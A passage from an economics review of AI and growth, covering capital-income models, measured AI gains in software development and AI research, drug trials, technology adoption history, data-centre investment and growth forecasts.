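The weakness of these models is that wage earners do all the saving. Berg, Buffie and Zanna (2017) object in *Should We Fear the Robot Revolution?* that most American wage earners have little to save. In their own models, workers spend what they earn and the owners of capital save and invest. Robots also make ordinary buildings and machines more useful, which encourages investment in both. Automation then raises income per person by 30 to 240% in the long run.

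In many of the scenarios that Berg and colleagues examine, wages stay below their original level for 20 to 50 years or more. If robots can replace people perfectly, wages never recover and the labour share approaches zero, yet the economy keeps growing. The same shift in income halves output in Imas's example. Growth continues in Berg and colleagues' model because owners invest their savings and firms can always sell what they make. A falling labour share therefore caps growth only if savings also fail to become investment or savers lose their income.

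### Transfers and publicly owned funds

Imas suggests that a public investment fund could own part of the economy's capital and pay dividends to everyone, as Alaska's Permanent Fund does on a small scale. People could not sell their shares, so they would not lose this income through fraud or a bad decision. The fund would address both problems, since households could spend the dividends and the fund could keep investing.

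The fund might have to be very large. In Imas's example, with baseline consumption at 40 and no investment, workers must receive about 57% of all income for output to stay at 100. If wages provide only 5%, and people spend dividends as readily as wages, the fund would have to pay out about 55% of all capital income. If people kept finding new products to buy, and this raised baseline consumption to 60, the fund would have to pay out only about 25%.

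Keeping output at 100 would also waste most of what AI made possible. If the economy could produce 200, households would need about 86% of all income to buy it, again assuming baseline consumption of 40 and no investment. Few governments could redistribute income on that scale, so much of the extra output would have to go into investment. A large fund would also take many years to build. In a slump like the one Fornaro and Wolf simulate, lower interest rates and tax cuts for workers could raise spending much sooner.

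## Measurements of AI at work in research and software

Most of the growth models assume a value for how much total output rises when AI speeds up part of the work. Software is the easiest place to measure this, because programmers leave a dated record of nearly every step. They save their work in small batches called commits and group these into pull requests, which are proposed changes that colleagues review before adding them to the product. A release is a finished version that people can install.

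### From code to released software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They worked out when each developer adopted each kind of AI tool, partly from Microsoft's internal records. They compared each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, because many people who seem not to use AI today use it privately.

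Code-completion tools raised the number of commits by 40%. Adding AI agents supervised by the programmer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work unsupervised brought it to 180%. The effect shrank at each stage after the commit.

| What a developer produces | Amount with all three kinds of tool, relative to no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
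| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a weak-link model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort, such as reviewing and testing. The elasticity of substitution that best fits the table is 0.25, lower than most of the values in the growth models. If a stage depends equally on the code it receives and on the people who check it, then with this elasticity, unlimited code would raise its output by only 26% with the same amount of checking. If programmers had spent half their time writing code and moved all of that time to checking, output could rise about 2.5-fold.

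The 0.25 comes from fitting the model to the same shrinking effects that the model is meant to explain, so it is not independent evidence of a weak link. Some of the shrinkage may also come from how output is counted. If AI writes longer code for the same job, lines of code will rise much more than useful output. But longer code can't easily explain the gap between the 180% rise in commits and the 30% rise in releases.

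### A company that tried to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their completed pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer completed 21.2 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, so the company reached its target after ten months.

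How much of this rise AI caused is less certain. He et al. found an increase of about 1.46 times when they compared developers who used AI with coworkers whose use had not changed in the same month. The rest of the rise came in early 2026 and reached everyone at once, so better AI may have caused all of it or none of it. Two stricter methods put the average effect of adopting AI at only 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. He et al. think these methods understate a benefit that grows with use.

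Developers can game a target like this by splitting one change into several, for example, but they apparently didn't, because the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Adopting AI raised output by about 44% in codebases started since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones. The heaviest users gained about threefold, while light users gained nothing. Spending on one of the AI tools rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month within nine months, so the tool's cost per pull request rose more than tenfold.

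The company's total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them rose 1.5-fold, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The company responded by automating more of the review process. AI reviewed 19% of pull requests before the target and 84% by the end, while the share reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%.

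The share of changes that the company reversed did not rise, so quality did not collapse. But code can work for years and still be hard to maintain, and He and colleagues could not measure that. If AI reviewers are good enough, the company removed a weak link within months, much faster than growth models based on past automation would suggest. If they aren't, the company has postponed some of the work, and output has grown less than it appears.

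This was an unusually favourable case, with enthusiastic management and no limits on AI spending. But reviewers are scarce elsewhere too. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms and found that only part of the gain in coding carried through to finished software. After firms adopted AI agents, reviews took longer and a larger share of changes needed revision.

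### A weak link or a lack of demand

Most of the shrinkage in the GitHub data happens before any customer sees the product, so weak demand can't directly cause it, although developers who expect no users may not bother to release anything. Demirer and colleagues also studied what happened after release on Apple's App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, sharply on two of the four platforms. Yet the total use of new apps in their first three months, which they measured by downloads or ratings, has not risen on any of them. If the number of new apps rises by 50% and total use stays the same, the average new app gets a third less use.

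The additional apps may be bad, or they may be good but people need time to find them. Demirer and colleagues say their data can't distinguish between the two. A third possibility is that people have no more time to spend on apps, so each new one can only take users from another. This would be satiation rather than a lack of income, since most apps are free to download. Many of the new apps would then bring their makers users without adding much to the economy, as in business stealing.

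An app store could separate these explanations by recommending a random selection of new apps to more people. If those people kept using the apps as much as earlier users of new apps did, the problem was discovery. If they soon deleted the apps, the problem was poor quality. If they used the new apps but spent that much less time on old ones, the limit was users' time.

Inside a company, a growing pile of finished code waiting for review would indicate a weak link, while reviewers with time to spare and projects cancelled for lack of customers would indicate weak demand. A company could also give extra reviewers to some teams at random and see whether those teams released more. The heavier loads and longer reviews reported by He and colleagues and by Chen and Stratton support a weak link at the review stage. The app data suggest a further limit among users, so both explanations are probably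 right, at different stages.

None of these data settle the question for the economy as a whole. Demirer and colleagues leave out software that companies buy or write for their own use, which doesn't need to attract users in an app store. An accounting firm that used to do without a custom program may now have one, and the benefit would appear as cheaper accounting.

### Trials of how much time AI saves

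Developers choose when to adopt AI, so even careful comparisons may confuse the effects of AI with the effects of developers' enthusiasm for it. METR has tried to avoid this problem with randomised trials. In the first, from February to June 2025, experienced developers worked on their own open-source projects and could use AI only on a random selection of tasks. The tasks where AI was allowed took 19% longer than the others. The result surprised many people and is still widely quoted, but it applies to AI tools that developers have long since replaced.

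A second trial began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that tasks with AI took 18% less time among developers who had also been in the first trial and 4% less among new recruits. Both uncertainty ranges included zero. METR considers these figures unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they held back tasks that they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided any task that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. The trial therefore excluded many of the tasks on which AI helped most, and the true time saving was probably larger.

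By November 2026, METR had stopped comparing work done with AI to work done without it. In the pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), it asked every participant to speed up a program that trains an AI model, and randomly assigned them one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. This design avoids the problem of developers refusing to work without AI, and it measures the benefit of a better model, which is what matters for a feedback loop. But it covers a single task with an obvious measure of success, and AI tends to do best on such tasks.

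AI can also save time without making work more valuable. A programmer who uses AI to draw an unneeded chart ten times faster, for example, has not become more useful. METR (2026) therefore asked technical workers separately about their speed and the value of their work to their team or its leaders. In that survey, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, workers estimated their own productivity gains at 1.4 to 2 times. These estimates are impressions, and the developers in the first trial had greatly overestimated how much AI helped them.

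### AI's share of AI research

AI companies' published figures for their own use of AI seem much larger. Chan and colleagues report how quickly the Anthropic figures mentioned earlier rose. AI's share of approved code went from a few per cent to over 80% in 16 months, and its share of research and development work went from 1% to 26% in five months. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the share of OpenAI's research computing power used to run coding AI grew a hundredfold in six months.

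AI can write a large share of code without raising productivity much. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2026) analysed 30 million commits and estimated that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States but had raised the output of code by only 3.6%. Some of what AI writes replaces code that people would have written almost as quickly. Coding is also only part of research. If it takes up 30% of researchers' time and AI does 80% of it without using any of their time, they save 24% of their time and can do about 1.3 times as much.

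Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimates a larger gain from the amount of code written at Anthropic, where staff added eight times as much per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa argues that under standard economic models, this implies that coding agents alone made researchers more than twice as productive. People who can write eight times as much code will shift towards projects that use more of it, so they gain more than the time they save on their old tasks. Others at METR disagree. The argument depends on a line of code being worth as much as it was before 2025. That is doubtful, because in the GitHub data a 17-fold rise in lines of code came with only 1.3 times as many releases.

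The most direct evidence is the pace of progress. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on the company's main index of capabilities were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The figure was 1.4 when METR included models from other companies.

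METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. But the 80% is a judgement, because METR compared one company with its own past and had no similar company without AI as a control. METR also found no bottleneck that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check this, since METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the removed material included the analysis of bottlenecks, which would be the most useful part for judging how long the acceleration can last.

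### The 15% threshold

If AI doubled research effort once, progress would speed up and then slow again as ideas became harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues calculate how much each improvement in AI would have to help research for AI progress to keep accelerating without more staff or computing power. They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7.

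Their condition multiplies three quantities:

return to research × gain in research effort per point × points gained from better algorithms > 1

The return to research, called r in the growth models, is set to one because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The third quantity, 6.5, comes from the relationship between computing power and test scores, and it implies that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must roughly double research effort, so each point must raise it by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

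The estimate of the actual gain starts with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In a survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. The table repeats the calculation for other gains.

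| Gain in productivity over 16 points | Gain per point |
|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 2% |
| 2 times | 4% |
| 4 times | 9% |
| 9.4 times | 15% |

There are several reasons to think 9% is too high. The fourfold figure comes from employees' impressions and refers to a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes the claim to mean that AI is worth as much to the company as having its technical staff do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast, and considers this very unlikely. Researchers are also only one input to research. If salaries make up a third of research costs and computing power the rest, a fourfold increase in what researchers do raises total research effort only about 1.6-fold, or 3% per point instead of 9%.

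However, an average over 16 points may not show a recent rise in the return. If the first eight points raised productivity by only 30% and the last eight supplied the rest of the fourfold gain, each of the last eight raised it by about 15%, which is right at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been increasing.

The threshold is uncertain too. It would be about 8% with the highest of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r (1.9), in which case the loop might already be strong enough, and 16% with their estimate for OpenAI (0.96). The calibration is therefore weak evidence that AI progress had not become self-sustaining by September 2026, and it doesn't rule out that happening soon.

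METR's finding of a doubled pace is consistent with the calibration, since Anthropic was still adding staff and chips. METR's trial of two models is closer to what the calibration needs, because Cunningham and colleagues ask for a randomised trial of the benefit of extra capability. A 1.8-fold speed-up equals 15% per point if the two models are about four points apart, and 9% if they are about seven. The speed-up would still have to hold for all research, not just one task, and for total research effort, not just people's time.

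Even with a loop above the threshold, the rest of the economy could lag if AI improved only in narrow capabilities. The calibration omits output and sales by design, so it can't show whether faster AI research would lead to explosive growth.

### Mathematics and drugs

Mathematics is a clear case of AI producing new ideas without customers for them. Nobody can patent a theorem and hardly anybody wants to buy one, so expected sales of proofs cannot explain why AI has become good at finding them. The improvement came from changes in the technology. A computer can check a formal proof, so an AI system can make many attempts and learn which ones succeed. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learned this way. In 2024, AlphaProof and a companion system for geometry solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems have since solved open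 research problems as well.

This is strong evidence for technology push, but somebody still had to pay for the computing power, and much of the money came from AI companies, which sell the models that find the proofs. The demand was for the models rather than the proofs, but it may have funded the proofs indirectly, as a kind of demonstration.

Success in mathematics is weak evidence about growth. Proofs add almost nothing to measured output until somebody uses them in a product, and Project Hindsight found that undirected research could take 20 years or more to reach one. Cunningham and colleagues think that if AI research accelerates, solutions to old puzzles in mathematics may arrive alongside slow progress in fields that are harder to test.

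In drug development, buyers will pay billions for a good drug, but a computer can't check whether it works. "How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?" (Jayatunga et al., 2024) found that 80 to 90% of AI-discovered molecules succeeded in the first phase of trials, which mainly tests safety, well above the usual rate. In the second phase, which tests whether a drug helps patients, about 40% succeeded. This was roughly the usual rate, though the sample was small.

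If those rates held, AI would be better at designing molecules that people can safely take than at choosing molecules that cure them. If success in the first phase rose from 60% to 85% and nothing else changed, each molecule entering trials would be about 42% more likely to become a drug. But companies would still need as many second-phase and third-phase trials per approval as before, and those are larger and more expensive.

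Drugs designed with AI also still need years of trials and approval. Insilico Medicine used AI to find a target for a lung disease and design a drug, rentosertib, in about 18 months. The first trial to show signs of benefit had only 71 patients and was published more than four years later. If AI cut the time to find a drug from four years to one and a half, but trials and approval still took eight, the whole process would shorten from 12 years to nine and a half, or by about a fifth.

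## Data on adoption, revenue and investment

Technologies that needed no trials or approval have also taken decades to spread. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, according to "The Dynamo and the Computer" (1990) by the economic historian Paul David. Rinehart (2026) testified to the US Senate's banking committee that electricity overtook steam only around 1920 and that the transition lasted until the 1940s.

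### Why earlier technologies spread slowly

A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned long shafts under the ceiling, and belts carried the power down to each machine. At first, many factory owners replaced the engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved some energy but changed little else. The larger gains came when they gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put up lighter, single-story buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the rest.

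To do this, they needed new factories and engineers who knew how to design them. Replacing a working factory was rarely profitable, so many owners waited for the old one to wear out. Productivity growth in manufacturing finally accelerated in the 1920s, and David found that the spread of motors could account statistically for about half of the acceleration. Fast-growing industries had switched earlier because they were building new factories anyway. If AI made the economy grow faster, that growth might likewise speed up AI adoption.

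In "An Exploration of Technology Diffusion" (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn measured adoption delays for 15 technologies across 166 countries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. The lag exceeded a century for steam and motor ships but was under ten years for the internet, and it was generally shorter for newer technologies. In their model, each year brings better machines of the same kind, and a country that starts late has fewer of these versions in use. Output from the technology rises steeply just after adoption and then flattens, so they can infer how long ago a country started from the shape of its output curve. They attribute at least a quarter of the differences in income per person between countries to differences in adoption.

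Comin and Martí Mestieri later found that the gap between rich and poor countries had narrowed in when they adopted technologies but widened in how intensively they used them. Surveys that measure only whether a firm uses AI could therefore be a poor guide to AI's economic effects.

A technology can spread slowly because it does not yet suit the work that users need done. The economist Daniel Gross found that early farm tractors spread quickly for ploughing fields and harvesting grain. Maize farmers largely waited until manufacturers developed tractors that could also work between rows of growing plants. If AI is still unsuitable for much of what firms do, better AI could speed up adoption even if people change their habits no faster.

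### Inventions that users have to make

Electric motors and computers are general-purpose technologies. Many industries use them, they keep improving, and they lead their users to make further inventions. AI seems to fit this description too. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg analyzed the economics of such technologies in 1995. A better computer chip does little for a hospital until somebody develops a scanner that uses it. Technology push and demand pull reinforce each other, because better chips make research on scanners more rewarding and sales of scanners make research on chips more rewarding.

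They can also delay each other. Suppose that improving an AI model costs $50 million, that a customer must spend $30 million to develop a use for it, and that the result is worth $100 million. The two companies would gain $20 million in total, but both would profit only if the customer paid between $50 million and $70 million for the model. If the customer fears a higher price after spending its $30 million, or the AI company fears a lower one after spending its $50 million, neither will start. Each customer's purchases also help pay for improvements that benefit customers in other industries, but customers don't take that into account. A large, dependable buyer can help, as the US military did for early semiconductors. An AI company that develops its own applications avoids part of the problem, since it doesn't have to negotiate a price for the model.

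Users' inventions also distort productivity statistics, an effect that Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson called the productivity J-curve in 2021. Suppose a firm's 100 employees produce 100 units, and it moves ten of them to reorganising its work around AI. Output drops to 90, so measured productivity falls by 10%, although those ten are building something valuable. Two years later, all 100 are back at their usual work and produce 115 units. Measured productivity has risen by 28% from its low, but part of that rise is a return on the reorganisation. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors estimated that counting such hidden investment for computer hardware and software would put American productivity in 2017 about 16% above the official level.

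The J-curve could hide a modest boom but hardly explosive growth. If firms raise their unmeasured investment from nothing to 2% of output within two years, official statistics will understate growth by about one percentage point a year. For the statistics to show 2% growth in a year when output grew by 30%, more than a fifth of all output would have to be unmeasured investment.

### How many firms use AI, and how much

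The US Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they have recently used AI. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, reports that 3.7% said yes in September 2023 and about 10% by late 2025. The bureau then broadened its question from "producing goods or services" to any business function, and the share jumped to about 18%.

The share of American firms answering yes to the broader question rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to the table in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The questionnaire has since replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" because of a presidential order, according to *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026). The new wording seems to have made little difference, since 25.0% said yes in the survey covering the two weeks to 1 November. If adoption follows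 the S-shaped curve typical of new technologies and keeps its pace of the past year, half of American firms will use AI by about the end of 2028 and 90% by 2033.

Other surveys give very different figures. The table adds Willison's average for large firms, two figures for workers, and the result from *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. The first figure for workers is from *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026), a Federal Reserve publication, and the second is from 金融界's *美联储论文揭示AI繁荣背后现实落差* (2026), a Chinese news summary of a Federal Reserve staff paper.

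| Who uses AI | Share | Period |
|---|---|---|
| US firms, in any business function | 25.0% | Late October 2026 |
| US firms with at least 250 employees | 40.7% | July to October 2026 |
| Firms in the survey of executives | 69% | Published early 2026 |
| US workers who use generative AI for work | 41% | November 2025 |
| US workers who use AI at work every day | About 10% | Early 2026 |

Part of the difference comes from how a survey counts firms. Most firms are small, so a survey that gives every firm equal weight mainly reflects small businesses. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, but that those firms accounted for 32% of employment.

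In the same working paper, 57% of firms that used AI applied it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Tabarrok adds that 64% changed nothing about the business in order to use AI, while 15% trained existing staff and 15% built new workflows. 金融界 reports that AI use in research and development is relatively low. Firms outside the AI industry have therefore barely begun to automate research.

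Executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, or about 4% of a 40-hour week. That is close to the share of factory power that electric motors supplied in 1899. The share of hours is a fairer comparison than the 25% of firms, because David's figure measured how much power the motors supplied, not how many factories owned one. Hours of use may understate AI's role, however, because a programmer can spend five minutes giving an agent a task that runs all night.

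### Productivity so far

In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI has had little effect on total productivity growth. American productivity has grown faster in recent years, but most of the improvement seems to have begun before generative AI spread. They still think large and lasting effects are likely.

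If AI were already raising productivity substantially, the effect should appear first in the industries that use it most, such as information, finance and professional services. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, compare these with less exposed industries. Productivity grows faster in the exposed group, but it also did before generative AI, and the gap has not clearly widened. One reason they suggest is that the time people save on a task, which experiments measure, may not raise a firm's output if that output depends on some other step.

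Executives are more positive about their own firms. American executives surveyed for *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reported productivity gains, although the measured gains were smaller than the perceived ones. The gains seemed to come mainly from innovation and higher demand, and less from cutting costs. This mildly supports the idea that AI can create new business as well as replace workers.

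The J-curve probably explains little so far about why the gains are missing from the statistics, though it is often cited as the reason. It requires firms to spend heavily on reorganising, and nearly two-thirds of those using AI have changed nothing. A simpler explanation is that most of the reorganisation has not started. If so, the gains may still come, but measured productivity may have to fall temporarily first.

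Slow diffusion might also explain why American productivity growth has been weak while research spending has risen for decades. Economists usually blame diminishing returns to research, but *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the American think tank EIG, describes work by Teresa Fort and colleagues that disputes this. Using more than four decades of data on American firms, they find that firms get at least as many ideas per research dollar as they used to, and that a firm's ideas still help it grow as much as before, but that something common to all firms has reduced their growth.

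EIG's possible explanations include slower diffusion of ideas from leading firms to the rest, an ageing population and regulation. In that case, AI researchers would find new ideas more easily than most growth models assume, but the extra ideas would do less for the economy. The evidence relies on patents, though. If firms now patent smaller improvements than they used to, patents per dollar could hold steady even while important ideas became harder to find.

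### Present sales and expected sales

The AI industry is a good test of technology push and demand pull because its products are new. Language models began as technology push. OpenAI developed GPT-2 before there was much of a market for such systems, and it launched ChatGPT in November 2022 as a free research preview. The surge in investment came later. American data-centre spending rose above its earlier trend in mid-2024, according to *The AI Boom’s Two Engines* (Furman, 2026). A researcher who looked only at the years since then would see investment responding to demand and could miss the earlier research that created that demand.

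Demand now has a much larger role. American spending on data centres and the computers and communications equipment inside them has reached about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP. Carollo and colleagues attribute the boom to "current and expected future demand for AI services". 金融界 reports Morgan Stanley's forecasts of capital spending by the large cloud companies and their newer, more specialised competitors:

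| Year | Capital spending | Increase on the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $946 billion | |
| 2027 | $1,660 billion | 75% |
| 2028 | $1,770 billion | 7% |

A simple calculation shows how much this depends on future sales. If half the money buys chips that last five years, the other half buys buildings and power equipment that last twenty, and investors want a return of 10% a year, then every $100 billion of spending must earn about $22.5 billion a year after running costs. The three years of spending together must earn nearly $1 trillion a year.

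Anthropic's spending reflects both present and expected sales. According to a securities filing reported in Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), the company's revenue that quarter was $17 billion, about twelve times that of a year earlier. Its operating loss was $567 million, or 3% of revenue, so customers paid for nearly all of its operating costs. (Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge.) Anthropic has also committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mainly on computing and infrastructure. That equals 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate, or a little over three years if sales double every year.

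Anthropic's current sales therefore pay for most of its current operations, but the promised computing power depends on future sales. Cunningham and colleagues observe that outside investors pay for much of AI companies' spending. This fits the expansion in computing power better than it fits Anthropic's current operations.

Large technology firms long paid for data centres out of profits, but they increasingly borrow. *AI and the global economy* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI firms raised $243 billion by selling bonds in 2025, up from $79 billion in 2023. Private lenders had also lent AI-related firms $200 billion by 2025. Firms that borrow have less time to wait for customers than firms that spend their own profits, because they have to make payments on fixed dates.

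Customers expect much less from AI than this investment seems to require. The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey predict that AI will raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% over three years. A gain of that size across the whole American economy would be worth roughly $470 billion a year. Even if AI companies captured all of it, they would receive only about half of the nearly $1 trillion calculated above. The comparison is rough, because AI companies also sell to households and to firms abroad, and some of the spending supports ordinary cloud services and advertising. Executives may also be underestimating AI, but if their forecast is about right, some of the investment will lose money.

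Firms have become good at predicting their own AI adoption. In 2023, they expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter within six months, but it grew by only 14%. By late 2025, slightly over 20% expected to be using AI six months later, and slightly over 21% were, according to a US Bureau of Economic Analysis study reported by TechInformed.

### Research computing after a disappointment

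AI companies use their computing power for research, for training new models and for serving customers. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, only about $2 billion of it on serving customers. This split has probably changed because sales have grown so much since then, but research and training still use chips that could otherwise serve customers.

If sales fell short, research could at first get more computing power. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and uses 60,000 for customers and 40,000 for research. If demand drops by a third, 20,000 chips become free, and research could use 60,000. Whether it does depends on the company's contracts. If the company has committed to renting the chips for ten years, it owes the rent anyway, so using them for research costs little extra. If it rents month by month, it will probably give them up to save money. Long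 commitments therefore protect research computing for a while, but they also make bankruptcy more likely.

The larger effect would be on growth in computing power. Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI imply that its research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. If the company stopped adding chips but kept hiring at the same pace, that growth would drop to about 1.3-fold a year. A company with disappointing sales would probably hire fewer people too. AI systems that did more of the research could make up for some of this, depending on whether they can replace experiments.

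Even if sales meet expectations, construction may not keep up with spending plans. 金融界 reports that the wait for some gas turbines has lengthened from two years to more than five, and that some local governments have restricted data centres because of their demand for electricity and water. With supply this tight, a moderate fall in expected sales might shorten the wait without reducing the number of data centres companies finish.

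An AI bust might do only modest direct damage to the American economy. Furman used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate that the data-centre boom had raised GDP by only 0.3%, because most of the equipment comes from abroad. Including the rise in share prices brings the figure to about 0.6%. If both reversed, growth would fall by about half a percentage point in the first year and a quarter of a point in the second. But his simulation treats a bust as a boom in reverse, and he asks whether that is realistic. Aldasoro and colleagues point out that falling asset prices could also make credit scarcer, which would hurt AI companies that need to borrow.

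### The argument that adoption sets the pace

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use the history of earlier technologies to predict AI's effects. They argue that the invention of AI methods, the development of products and the adoption of those products each have their own speed limits. A language model may pass a medical examination years before anyone turns it into a tool that doctors can rely on. Hospitals then have to change their procedures, train staff and settle who is liable for mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect the economic transformation to take decades.

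Slow adoption can in turn slow invention. A company developing self-driving cars learns from every mile they drive, but it can only put as many on the road as is reasonably safe. In such fields, faster laboratory research won't fully replace experience.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, still hold that people and organisations will limit the pace of change more than AI's capabilities will. But they expect those capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they object to pointing out a bottleneck without asking how to ease it. For example, clinical trials take years, which could delay AI's use in curing most diseases, so they ask how to make trials faster, perhaps by testing more drugs in computer simulations and reforming drug regulators.

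The adoption data fit their argument reasonably well, since AI has reached many firms but changed few of them. History gives weaker support to the prediction that change will take decades. Comin and Hobijn found shorter adoption lags for newer technologies, and most offices can use AI on the computers they already own, without new wiring or machinery. Reorganising work is harder to speed up, but AI agents might do part of it by connecting software systems or rewriting procedures. New firms can also organise themselves around AI from the start, as firms did with electricity in the fast-growing industries that electrified first. Yotzov and colleagues find that younger firms already use AI more.

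### AI companies as their own customers

Supporters of a software intelligence explosion can accept all of this and reply that AI companies don't have to wait for anyone else. When Anthropic or OpenAI develops a better coding agent, its researchers can start using it the same day. The company doesn't need to find a customer or agree a price, and its staff already know how the system works. In Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's terms, the maker of the technology is also its most important user, which removes much of the delay between maker and user.

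The evidence supports this reply. While most firms used AI lightly or not at all, Anthropic gave AI a rapidly growing share of its research work within months, and METR found that the company's models were improving faster than before. Adoption can therefore be rapid in one industry while it is slow everywhere else.

Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap in AI performance between tasks whose results are easy to check and open-ended ones. In their first tests of whether AI agents could conduct open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. If humans still have to choose what to study, that step could become a weak link however eagerly AI companies adopt their own systems. The tests covered particular agents, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat them as models improve.

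The reply is a much weaker argument for explosive economic growth. If the AI sector starts at 2.5% of the economy and doubles every year while everything else grows by 2% a year, total growth is about 4.5% in the first year, 11% in the third and 29% in the fifth. By the end of that fifth year, the AI sector makes up 43% of the economy. Its own researchers could not use that much output. It would have to sell most of it to hospitals, builders, shops and households, or keep investing in chips and power stations in the hope that those customers would eventually buy.

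## Forecasts, surveys and bets

Forecasters disagree widely about how fast output will grow as AI spreads. Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) collects predictions published since 2023, mostly covering about ten years. The lowest comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu and the highest from the GATE model. The collection also includes forecasts by the Penn Wharton Budget Model, Goldman Sachs, Philippe Aghion with Simon Bunel, and Anton Korinek with Donghyun Suh.

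| Forecast | Extra growth from AI, percentage points a year | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | 0.07 | AI profitably takes over 4.6% of tasks within ten years |
| Penn Wharton, 2025 | 0.15 | AI affects 10 to 15% of GDP within two decades |
| Aghion and Bunel, 2024 | 0.7 to 1.3 | Acemoglu's method with higher inputs, or gains like those from earlier technologies |
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | 1.5 | AI could replace up to a quarter of current work, and firms adopt it widely |
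| Korinek and Suh, 2024 | About 18 | AI can do all work within 20 years |
| GATE, 2025 | About 30 | Computing power grows enough to automate most tasks within 20 years |

The last two figures are for total growth, so AI's contribution is a few points smaller. The forecasts also cover different quantities, such as US productivity and world output.

Acemoglu estimates that AI could help with about 20% of American tasks and that firms would find it profitable to automate 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks. If each automated task saves 27% of its labour cost, and labour makes up a little over half of total costs, productivity rises by about 0.7% over ten years. Aghion and Bunel put other numbers into the same formula and got a gain about ten times as large. The formula includes only savings on existing tasks, so it leaves out new products and faster research.

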